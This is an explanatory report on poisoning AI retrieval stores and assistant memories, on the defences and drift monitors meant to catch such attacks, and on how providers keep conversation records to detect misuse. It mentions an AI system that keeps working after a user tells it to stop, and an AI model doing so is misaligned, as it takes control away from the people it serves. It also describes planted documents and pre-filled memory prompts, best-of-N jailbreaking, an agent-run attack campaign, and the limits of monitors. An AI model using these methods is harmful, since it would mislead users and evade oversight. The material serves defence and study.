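For each target question, Zou and colleagues planted five texts in a store of nearly 2.7 million texts (about 0.0002% of the total), and the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker could not read the store or query the model, but chose the exact questions in advance.

Unlike this experiment's basic search, many working systems cut documents into short passages and use a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the PoisonedRAG attack under these conditions in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. On one set of questions, its success with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%, partly because cutting up the documents separated parts of the planted text that had to work together. When they wrote passages that each made sense alone, success rose to 92%, and four published defences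 reduced it only to between 69% and 84%. The stronger attack requires the attacker to have open models similar to those in the target system, but it shows that a low success rate in a re-test may reflect an outdated attack rather than a safe system.

An attacker's document has to outrank the other texts on the same subject, so the size of the whole store is a poor measure of the danger. *ImportSnare* (2025) planted false programming documentation, and the attack began to improve once poisoned documents exceeded 3% of those on the target topic, or 0.01% of the whole store. The success rate of *MIRAGE* (2025), which used a single planted document, fell from 78% to 63% as the number of correct documents on the question rose from one to five. Obscure subjects, such as a new product or a rare illness, are probably easier to poison than well-documented ones.

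### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented real case involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant promotional notes in assistants' memories. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law. Most of the prompts were in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and some used free, ready-made tools advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

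Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many later answers changed. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its Copilot assistant. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a promoted supplier is hypothetical. Still, the findings show that ordinary companies have a commercial reason to try to poison an assistant's memory.

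People also plant text where AI research assistants will find it. According to *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting such attacks. In the paper's simulation, planting about 13 words on one page made three research systems mention the planted content in 22–37% of cases.

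### Damage and repair

A poisoned note in a personal memory affects one user, while a poisoned model can affect everyone who uses it. Shared stores fall in between. At the hospital, one bad entry could mislead every doctor and nurse, and a poisoned web page can mislead any assistant that reads it. Memory poisoning also takes effect immediately, whereas false ratings have no effect until the developer trains on them.

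Repair is easier in principle, because a poisoned entry can be deleted without retraining, but the content may already have spread. When an agent acts on a planted note, it may save a record of what it did, which creates a second poisoned entry. With one memory system and a tuned attack, Yang and colleagues found at least one such later entry in 63% of the sessions where poisoned content came back. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that deleting an item may leave behind its embedding, a summary, a cached copy or a shared file.

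*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a test case in which an agent stored one false conclusion three times, as an observation, a derived fact and a short answer. With some repair methods, the agent still answered wrongly after all three entries were deleted. The methods that worked also replayed the earlier steps. Chen and colleagues used the same neutral prompt each time to ask agents to clean up their own memories. In 56.1% of the poisoned cases, the agents removed the planted content and kept everything they should have kept. Deleting a memory also cannot reverse a payment or retrieve a file that the agent has already sent.

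### Which defences work

One approach is to separate instructions from data, so that the assistant can read a web page without following instructions in it. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside text as untrusted and told each model not to form memories from it. The table gives the share of planted preferences that the models still saved.

| Model | No defence | With marking and warning | After the attacker adapts |
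|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

This worked very well on four models and badly on DeepSeek. An automatically refined warning without the marking did better at first, but an adapted attack raised its failure rate on Kimi from 6% to 65%. Dash and colleagues make the more basic objection that some planted text contains no instruction, only a plausible false fact that the assistant saves because it seems relevant, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it.

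Recording where each memory came from addresses this problem better. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that attackers can earn a high trust score by sounding confident if the system judges only the content. Its method instead uses the lower of two scores, one for content and one for origin, so confident wording cannot make up for a doubtful source. Scoring without such a limit can fail badly. In one run, Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones. In another, it accepted 82 memories with a perfect score, although 54 of them were poisoned.

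Origin records also help after an attack. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent memory, tested clean-up methods on a store with 30 planted entries, using this score:

recovery = H(share of poison removed, share of good memories kept) × resistance to the poison returning

H is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which is low if either share is low, so doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. Origin records and rollback to an earlier state worked best. A scanner that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036. When an instruction shared an entry with a true fact, no automatic method could remove the instruction without losing the fact, so those entries needed human review.

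Whenever an assistant rewrites a note in its memory, the record of the note's origin must carry over, or a summary will look like the assistant's own thought. A trusted site may also contain comments from strangers. Tracking origins and allowing rollback also reduce privacy, because a record of where every note came from shows which pages and emails the user opened, and rollback requires the company to keep old copies of the memory.

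Expiry dates would have prevented the late payment in the example from Chen and colleagues, and they limit how long an unnoticed entry can do harm. They don't prevent harm in the first days, when the planted entry is as recent as any other. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues made their system trust entries less as they aged, but this had no effect in the run that rejected every entry, because no entries remained. Expiry also deletes useful facts, such as an allergy, unless the system treats them differently.

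Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete any they do not recognise. This takes little effort and can catch a crude advertisement. But users who did not write most of the notes cannot easily tell which ones were planted, and a planted preference can look ordinary. Research reviewed in *What should AI forget?* (2026) found that people often have an incomplete idea of what an assistant remembers and how it uses it. Showing users each new note and its source when the assistant saves it would probably help more, because they would still remember what they were reading.

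## Telling an attack from ordinary change in the data

Developers watch for drift in the data they collect, partly to catch attacks early. A burst of planted ratings changes the data, but so does a school holiday, a news story or an update to the model. The usual measures detect only that recent data differ from a baseline, so someone then has to find out why.

### What can change

Let x stand for a user's question, ŷ for the system's answer and y for the correct answer. Drift can affect the mix of questions, P(x), as when the pharmacy gets a new drug. It can also affect the mix of answers the system gives, P(ŷ), as when they become longer, or the relation between questions and correct answers, P(y | x), as when a dose is revised.

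A company can measure inputs and outputs from its logs. To measure how inputs relate to correct answers, it needs those answers, which often arrive late or never. Banks may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). A chatbot's developer may never learn that a user got bad advice. Rao and colleagues list missing and delayed correct answers among the barriers to monitoring, and describe the choice of baselines and alarm thresholds as an unsolved problem.

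Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested monitoring on about 590,000 card transactions, with the correct answers delayed by 30 to 180 days. Indicators that need no correct answers always detected changes in the inputs, but they never detected a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs looked the same. If a company retrains during the delay, poisoned data can enter the model before the correct answers expose it. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives a similar example. A classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and three types of monitor gave no reliable alarm.

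*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes a way to separate changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers, when those answers are available. One program classifies data as old or new using only the inputs, and another also uses the correct answers. If the answers don't improve the classification, the relation has probably stayed the same. The method raised no false alarms in 40 simulated runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. When the correct answers arrived 1,000 or 2,000 examples late, the method detected changes in the relation later by exactly the same number of examples.

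The distinction affects what the company should do. In Oda's tests, retraining after a change in the relation raised accuracy by up to 25.8 percentage points. Retraining after a change in the inputs alone used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy by 0.2 points. But an attacker can cause either kind of change, so the company cannot determine whether it is under attack just by correctly identifying which kind occurred.

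### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their customers still resemble the people on whose data they built a credit-scoring model. It works for any data that a company can sort into categories:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

- i runs over the categories, such as topics of conversation.
- pᵢ is the category's current share and qᵢ is its share in the baseline.
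- ln is the natural logarithm.

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so every change adds to the total and a rise in one category can't cancel a fall in another. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats a PSI below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. These limits are rules of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues consider hard to justify statistically.

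Suppose half of the conversations with a pharmacy's assistant are about prescriptions and half about other things. The prescription share then grows by one percentage point a week until, after 20 weeks, the split is 70/30. Compared with the original baseline, the PSI is:

(0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70 / 0.50) + (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 / 0.50) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

The result depends heavily on the baseline:

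| Baseline for week 20 | Split in the baseline | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Previous week | 69/31 | 0.0005 |
| Average of the previous 4 weeks | 67.5/32.5 | 0.003 |
| Average of the previous 12 weeks | 63.5/36.5 | 0.02 |
| Original data | 50/50 | 0.17 |

Every week-to-week comparison in these 20 weeks stays below 0.001. If the developer automatically replaces the baseline with recent data, each small change becomes part of the baseline, and the system can change a lot over time without triggering an alarm. This helps an attacker who adds data slowly.

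A fixed baseline helps, but it can still raise an alarm late. The index in this example is at 0.17 and would not reach the usual alarm level of 0.2 until week 22. A fixed baseline also keeps causing alarms after a harmless permanent change, until someone replaces it. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendations, compares each run with baselines from two windows of past runs, partly to catch gradual decline.

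A developer can use a rolling baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes, and replace the fixed one only after a person has explained why the new data differ from it. Oda's method resets its baseline automatically after an alarm. This is convenient for ordinary drift, but in an attack it would make the attacker's data the new standard. The developer can keep a fixed baseline without keeping the conversations, since the PSI requires only each category's share. However, without the old conversations, the developer can't re-sort them if it later changes the categories.

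### False alarms over time

Recent data differ a little from the baseline by chance, even when nothing has really changed. Statistical tests limit how often this causes an alarm, typically to 5% of tests. A company that tests once a week for three years runs 156 tests, so it should expect about 8 false alarms (156 × 0.05) if nothing really changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of having no false alarms in that time is about 1 in 3,000. If the company tests ten separate measures each week, the expected number rises to 78.

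Measures with a fixed alarm level raise more false alarms when samples are small. With k categories, n current records and a large baseline, chance alone gives an average population stability index (PSI) of about (k − 1)/n. For ten categories and 50 records that is 0.18, already close to the alarm level. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on income data with 14 features and no drift. The PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on 1.6 days with 200. With 250 or more, it raised almost none. A business with few users could easily mistake this sampling noise for constant change in its data. With very large samples, significance tests detect changes too small to matter.

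The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 156 tests, the limit for each falls from 5% to about 0.03%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in three years to at most 5%. But a change must then be about 3.6 standard errors from normal to cause an alarm, instead of about 2, so the company notices real changes later. It must also decide in advance how many tests it will run. Singh's detailed results don't support the paper's conclusion that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, because they list the same counts with and without it.

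Sequential tests avoid that last problem by accumulating evidence in a running score. Suppose 90% of an assistant's answers normally pass a check. The score starts at 1, and the company multiplies it by 0.9 after each pass and by 1.9 after each failure. While the pass rate stays at 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore set the alarm at 20 and check after every answer indefinitely, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%. If the pass rate is 80% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 answers.

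Statisticians call this running score an e-process. In general, the multiplier is 1 + λ(m − x), where m is the normal average, x is the new result and λ sets how strongly each result counts. The example uses λ = 1 and m = 0.9. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) compared a sequential test of this type with an ordinary test, both with a permitted error of 10%. Under continuous monitoring, the ordinary test quickly exceeded that limit, while the sequential test stayed within it.

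During a long quiet period the method's score sinks towards zero, and it then takes hundreds of bad results to raise it again. Oda's version deals with this by starting new scores at intervals and dividing the permitted error among them. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that real data may not meet. If harder questions arrive every Monday, for example, the pass rate will dip without any lasting change. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs on real forecasting data, at every alarm level tried. A company should therefore test its detector on data from a period it knows was normal before trusting the stated error rate.

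### Evidence from language models

Little of the published work on monitoring comes from live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals and from vendors' claims.

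The model used to monitor a language model can also change. Companies often use one model as a judge to grade another's answers, and the judge's provider may update it without notice. A fall in the average grade could then mean worse answers or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addressed this by having the current judge regrade, at every fifth step, one answer from a set of 200 that people had already graded. Since these answers never change, a lasting shift in their grades suggests that the judge has changed.

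Li tested the method on two public datasets, in simulated streams of 1,200 items:

| Test | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, repeated after every new grade: false alarms with no change | 75% | 67% |
| Li's sequential test: false alarms with no change | 3% | 3% |
| New version of the judge, correctly identified | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Real fall in answer quality, correctly identified | 41 of 60 runs | 56 of 60 runs |

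Identifying the new judge required a lot of regrading. When the method used 50 answers and regraded one every twenty steps, it detected the new version of the judge in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The full method cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge grade everything. It also relies on the human grades remaining correct, so the company has to update them when its standards change.

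Repeating a fixed question can reveal changes in the model itself, because a systematic change in the response has to come from the model or the equipment running it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its possible first words or word fragments. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training, at an estimated cost of 14 cents per service per year. On the live services, it found 37 suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details and two did not reply, so the team could not confirm the changes or find their causes. Many services do not reveal these probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the output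 text and costs a thirtieth as much as the next-best method of that type.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) compares a week of live requests to create Excel files with the company's older test questions, using category labels instead of the users' text. The test set scored 0.284 for similarity to the live requests, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than a random match. The assistant's average accuracy grade was 4.29 out of 5 on the old questions and 3.71 on new synthetic questions that matched live use more closely. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test inflated the grades. That is plausible, although some of the difference may come from the synthetic questions themselves. Staff had chosen the old questions to cover the product's functions rather than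 to reflect how people used it, so the poor match doesn't show how much use had changed over time.

### When someone alters the data on purpose

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, pointed out that existing detectors assumed every change was genuine. An attacker can exploit this by injecting false data that either imitates a change, so that the system adapts when it shouldn't, or obscures a real change and delays the system's response.

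Later experiments confirm that an ordinary drift alarm is a poor indicator of poisoned data. *Online AutoML* (2026) checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records in data from networks of connected devices. When the attacker reversed labels, none did. In one case where the attacker added noise, one of 24 alarms did. This measure is strict, because an alarm shortly after a poisoned record would not count. Still, an investigator who examined only the records that set off the alarms would have missed nearly all of the poisoned records.

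Detectors do better when they also check where data come from. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested this on two networks, one of them from Reddit. A standard detector raised false alarms during harmless drift and missed all four simulated attacks. A version that also checked whether each item fitted its surroundings in the network raised no alarms during the harmless drift and detected every attack. When the attack built up gradually, the alarm came only after 18 to 26 steps out of 50. For user ratings, a comparable detector might check whether a burst of similar ratings comes from accounts opened on the same day. The developer would have to keep ratings linked to accounts to check this, which increases the privacy risk.

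Attacks that affect a small share of the data are hard to detect. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) studied groups of language models with a hostile member. When behaviour was altered in a tenth of the data, the drift score was 0.036, close to the 0.033 produced by chance alone. With a fifth of the data altered, the score rose to 0.074, which was easy to detect.

Feedback poisoning may involve far smaller shares of the data. Suppose a developer receives a million ratings a week and a tenth of them are negative. The number of negative ratings would typically vary by about 300 from week to week by chance alone. If an attacker added 200 negative ratings, the number of poisoned examples in the main experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance in the weekly total.

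Splitting the data by topic gives the developer a much better chance of spotting an attack. If a topic normally attracts 50 ratings a week, another 200 will stand out. Li found the same pattern with falling quality, where a single test on all the data never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but separate tests for each topic could. However, testing 1,000 topics a week with a 5% error rate would produce about 50 false alarms, and stricter limits would again delay the detection of real attacks.

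### Protecting the record

After an alarm, staff can compare its date with the dates of model updates, changes to the judge, new baselines and bulk account registrations. This works only if nobody has altered the record of those events. An intruder or dishonest employee who can edit the baseline could also prevent the alarm.

A hash-chained log makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short digital fingerprint, and changing the text changes the fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the previous one:

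hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, n is the entry's number and hₙ is its fingerprint. If someone changes a rating from March, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the log. Correcting the fingerprint breaks the link to the next entry, and the same happens with each later entry until the end of the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, uses such a chain and can report where the first break occurs.

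Someone with full control of the log can still rewrite it from any point and recalculate all the later fingerprints. They can also remove the latest entries, since, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To expose such changes, the company can regularly send the latest fingerprint and the number of entries to an outside party. If the company keeps everything itself, outsiders have to trust it, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

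The program that records ratings should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. A separate account should delete expired data but be unable to add ratings, and the log should record each deletion. An attacker who steals one set of credentials then can't both plant data and remove the evidence. An administrator who controls both accounts still can, so the company also needs the outside copy of the fingerprint.

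A permanent log can still allow personal data to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its checks. The fingerprint of something short, such as a date of birth, can still reveal it, because anyone can calculate the fingerprints of all possible dates and look for a match. Adding a random string to the content before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting that string along with the content, prevents this.

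A valid hash chain does not prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. To check completeness, a company can count incoming requests at a separate point and compare the count with the application's log.

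A chain also cannot prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Dishonest ratings and mistaken safety flags get valid fingerprints too. If an attacker submits false ratings through the normal button, the application's log and the outside log will still match.

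## Keeping conversations to detect misuse across sessions

Some kinds of misuse become visible only when a person or program reads many requests together, which requires stored records. Those records can leak, and staff can read them. Some businesses use AI under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the provider keeps nothing, and in 2026 these agreements came into conflict with safety monitoring.

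### Why checking single requests is not enough

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they may show that someone is preparing a break-in.

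Other attacks depend on repetition. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of succeeding, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A program that compares requests could detect the repetition early, while a filter that judges each request alone would have to block all 300.

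Stolen logins are also hard to spot from a single request, because the account is genuine and only a change in its behaviour reveals the theft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The AI system can also be at fault, for instance by continuing a task after the user has told it to stop.

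Reading requests together improves detection, but it doesn't prove that a user is guilty. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a break-in, and each of three suspicious questions is ten times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. After one question, the chance that the user is an attacker is about 1 in 10,000. After all three, if the questions are independent evidence, it is about 1 in 100, so about 99 of every 100 people flagged at this level would still be innocent. Someone still has to review the flagged conversations, and much of the dispute in 2026 was about who should do it.

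It is also unclear how long the record needs to be. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack. This supports keeping data for some days, but does not show that keeping it for 30 days would detect much more misuse than keeping it for seven. An attacker could also wait more than a month between steps.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

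The retention rule that Anthropic introduced on 9 June 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models it designates as "covered models". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with additional safeguards. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use these models, but could keep ZDR in their other workspaces and for older models.

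By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A log records every access, and the reviewers cannot suppress or change it. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of who looked at their data. Anthropic automatically deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

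These controls protect well against casual snooping but less well against mistaken flags, which can both open a conversation to a reviewer and extend the time that Anthropic keeps it. A law firm could trigger a mistaken flag by asking about a client's hacking case.

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. The company considered the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

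The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use an outside provider to store personal data under certain conditions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the law when it says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the GDPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more cautiously calls such storage awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

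Anthropic describes the objections in more detail in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business that adds another company to those holding its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. It also has to check how the new company stores and audits the data. Many businesses have strict rules on who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, so they wanted any human review done by their own staff. According to Anthropic, most of them understood why it wanted a record but objected to Anthropic holding it.

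### What is in force in December 2026

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing (PSP), in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems would look for patterns across conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The next day Douglas wrote that Anthropic had been working on a similar system with more than 100 customers. Anthropic announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and promised eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models until EFS was ready. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the public beta opened in late November.

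The 30-day rule remains the default for six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The company added the latest two, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The wording is now "at least 30 days", which sets no firm upper limit. Eligible customers can use the three Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications, but Anthropic describes this as a temporary step towards EFS and may withdraw it. The offer does not cover the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use.

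OpenAI can also require retention. Approved customers can still get plain ZDR or ZDR with PSP. But OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after written notice. It has two arrangements for this:

- Under Private Retention with PSP, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. No person reviews the content unless the law requires it.
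- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

The two companies' rules are therefore closer than they seemed in August. Anthropic requires retention for its strongest models unless a customer qualifies for an exception, while OpenAI allows zero data retention (ZDR) for approved customers unless it decides otherwise in a particular case.

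Providers can still keep some data where ZDR applies. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse images also applies under PSP. Its servers may keep encrypted intermediate results of a prompt for up to 24 hours so that the model can process repeated text faster. ZDR does not cover some OpenAI features, including stored files and saved conversations, so a customer that uses them may leave data with the company.

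### How the two designs work

Both designs let the customer hold the record while the provider's software searches it:

| Step | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | The customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses this | Infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI's servers |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer |
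| What the software reads | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| What the customer receives | A "Safety Case" without prompts or responses | A full alert |
| What the provider's staff receive | Not specified in the announcement | The category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | The customer's security team | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement |
| What happens on appeal | Not specified in the announcement | The customer may show OpenAI the content |

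Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and spends a week using the bank's AI agent to look for weaknesses in its network. The usual safety classifiers check each request as it arrives and find nothing serious enough to block. With EFS, the bank keeps the prompts and answers in its own cloud account. Automated systems scan the recent traffic, detect the pattern and create a Safety Case. The bank's security team retrieves the case from storage or through an API and can feed it into the system that collects its other security alerts. The team then checks the bank's own logs to see what the thief did.

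PSP would work in much the same way, except that OpenAI also receives a signal it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff don't get to read the conversation, even when it is flagged.

This difference matters most when the customer is the attacker. A bank has good reason to investigate a stolen login, but a criminal who has set up a company to get API access will ignore an alert about his own activity. In that case, the signal to OpenAI lets it respond. Anthropic's announcement emphasises flags that go directly to customers and doesn't explain what Anthropic itself learns from them. However, Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers with temporary ZDR, and it chooses which organisations are eligible.

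OpenAI's design has a corresponding weakness when a flag is wrong. Its staff may have to decide on enforcement knowing only, for example, that an alert was severe and concerned cyberattacks. A customer can share the conversation to support an appeal, but a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to. It would then have to argue without the best evidence or give up the confidentiality it chose the system to protect. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under EFS, the customer does this work and needs staff with the time and skill for it.

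EFS also has separate options for customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review, so a business that turns on only the first has not ruled out human review by Anthropic. Pogorelec reports that Amazon and Google operate the safeguards themselves for Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, and that support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, was still to come in late November. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfers.

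### What customers still have to trust

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* suggests that people who send private data to an AI service should know where the company stores the data, for how long, and what it does with it. The new systems mainly change where the data is stored.

Customers whose conversations are encrypted must still trust the provider, because a program can't search conversations for signs of an attack without reading them. Even if OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's key, the monitoring software must be able to use that key or receive the decrypted text. The customer then relies on the provider not to change the software to copy out more than it should.

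A narrow signal limits how much an alert can reveal. An alert with 20 possible categories and five levels of severity has 100 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information, about as much as one typed character. It could hardly reveal the wording of a contract, but the category alone may be sensitive, as when a drug company's account repeatedly triggers alerts about biological weapons.

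The provider has to trust the customer as well. Someone who controls a storage account can often delete or alter its contents, and an intruder with an administrator's stolen login might do so before the software reads the data. The provider could detect this by keeping a fingerprint of each conversation, as in a hash-chained log, but not the text. Neither announcement mentions such a check.

The record also creates a risk that plain ZDR avoids. Under plain ZDR, the provider discards the content after each request, and the customer may not have kept a copy either. EFS and PSP both need a history to search, so a customer that kept no logs must start keeping them. If an employee asks the company's assistant about a grievance against a manager, the text may be kept in a storage account that the employer controls. A system that gives the business privacy from the AI provider may therefore reduce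 employees' privacy from the business. Anthropic lets customers set access policies and record who opens the logs, but these measures protect employees only if the employer wants them to.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Anthropic's includes praise from many customers, including Wells Fargo and Stripe, mostly about who holds the data. Anthropic also worked with eight members of a banking security group. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they wanted to settle who holds the data and keys, what automated review can see and when, if ever, a person may look. These are sensible requirements for confidentiality, but meeting them does not show that the system catches attackers. The case of the 50 organisations shows that attacks across sessions happen, but not how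 often either system would have caught them.

The Next Web pointed out that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim when the company announced PSP. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its API documentation now refers customers to one. Anthropic has a white paper on its privacy controls and the threats to retained data. These papers help customers' engineers judge a design, but they are the companies' own accounts. An independent test would plant simulated attacks among ordinary traffic, measure how many the software found, and check whether any customer content reached the provider's staff.

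Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and related techniques can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

### Confidential computing and Private Inference

ZDR and customer-held keys concern stored data. The model still has to process each prompt, and on an ordinary server someone with enough access could read the text while it is in memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. It uses processors that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and encrypt the memory it uses. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment, and it works roughly as follows:

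1. The server loads the program into the isolated area, and the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that ultimately depends on the manufacturer. This step is called attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. If they match, the customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only the isolated program can read it. The model answers inside the isolated area, and the program encrypts the reply before sending it back.

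In principle, the company that runs the server cannot read the prompt at any stage. Cryptographers have also developed methods that compute directly on encrypted data and rely less on the hardware, but *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that these still require too much computation to be practical for large language models.

OpenAI is testing this approach under the name Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that prompts and responses stay encrypted during processing in isolated hardware, and that outsiders can verify its security. OpenAI needs more of this hardware before a wider release and has given no date for one. The product is in alpha and has no public price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI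 offers it alongside ZDR with PSP, so together the two could cover data during processing and in storage.

*private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind. It argues that they offer real privacy benefits but weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption, in which only the people communicating can read a message. Users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring, among others.

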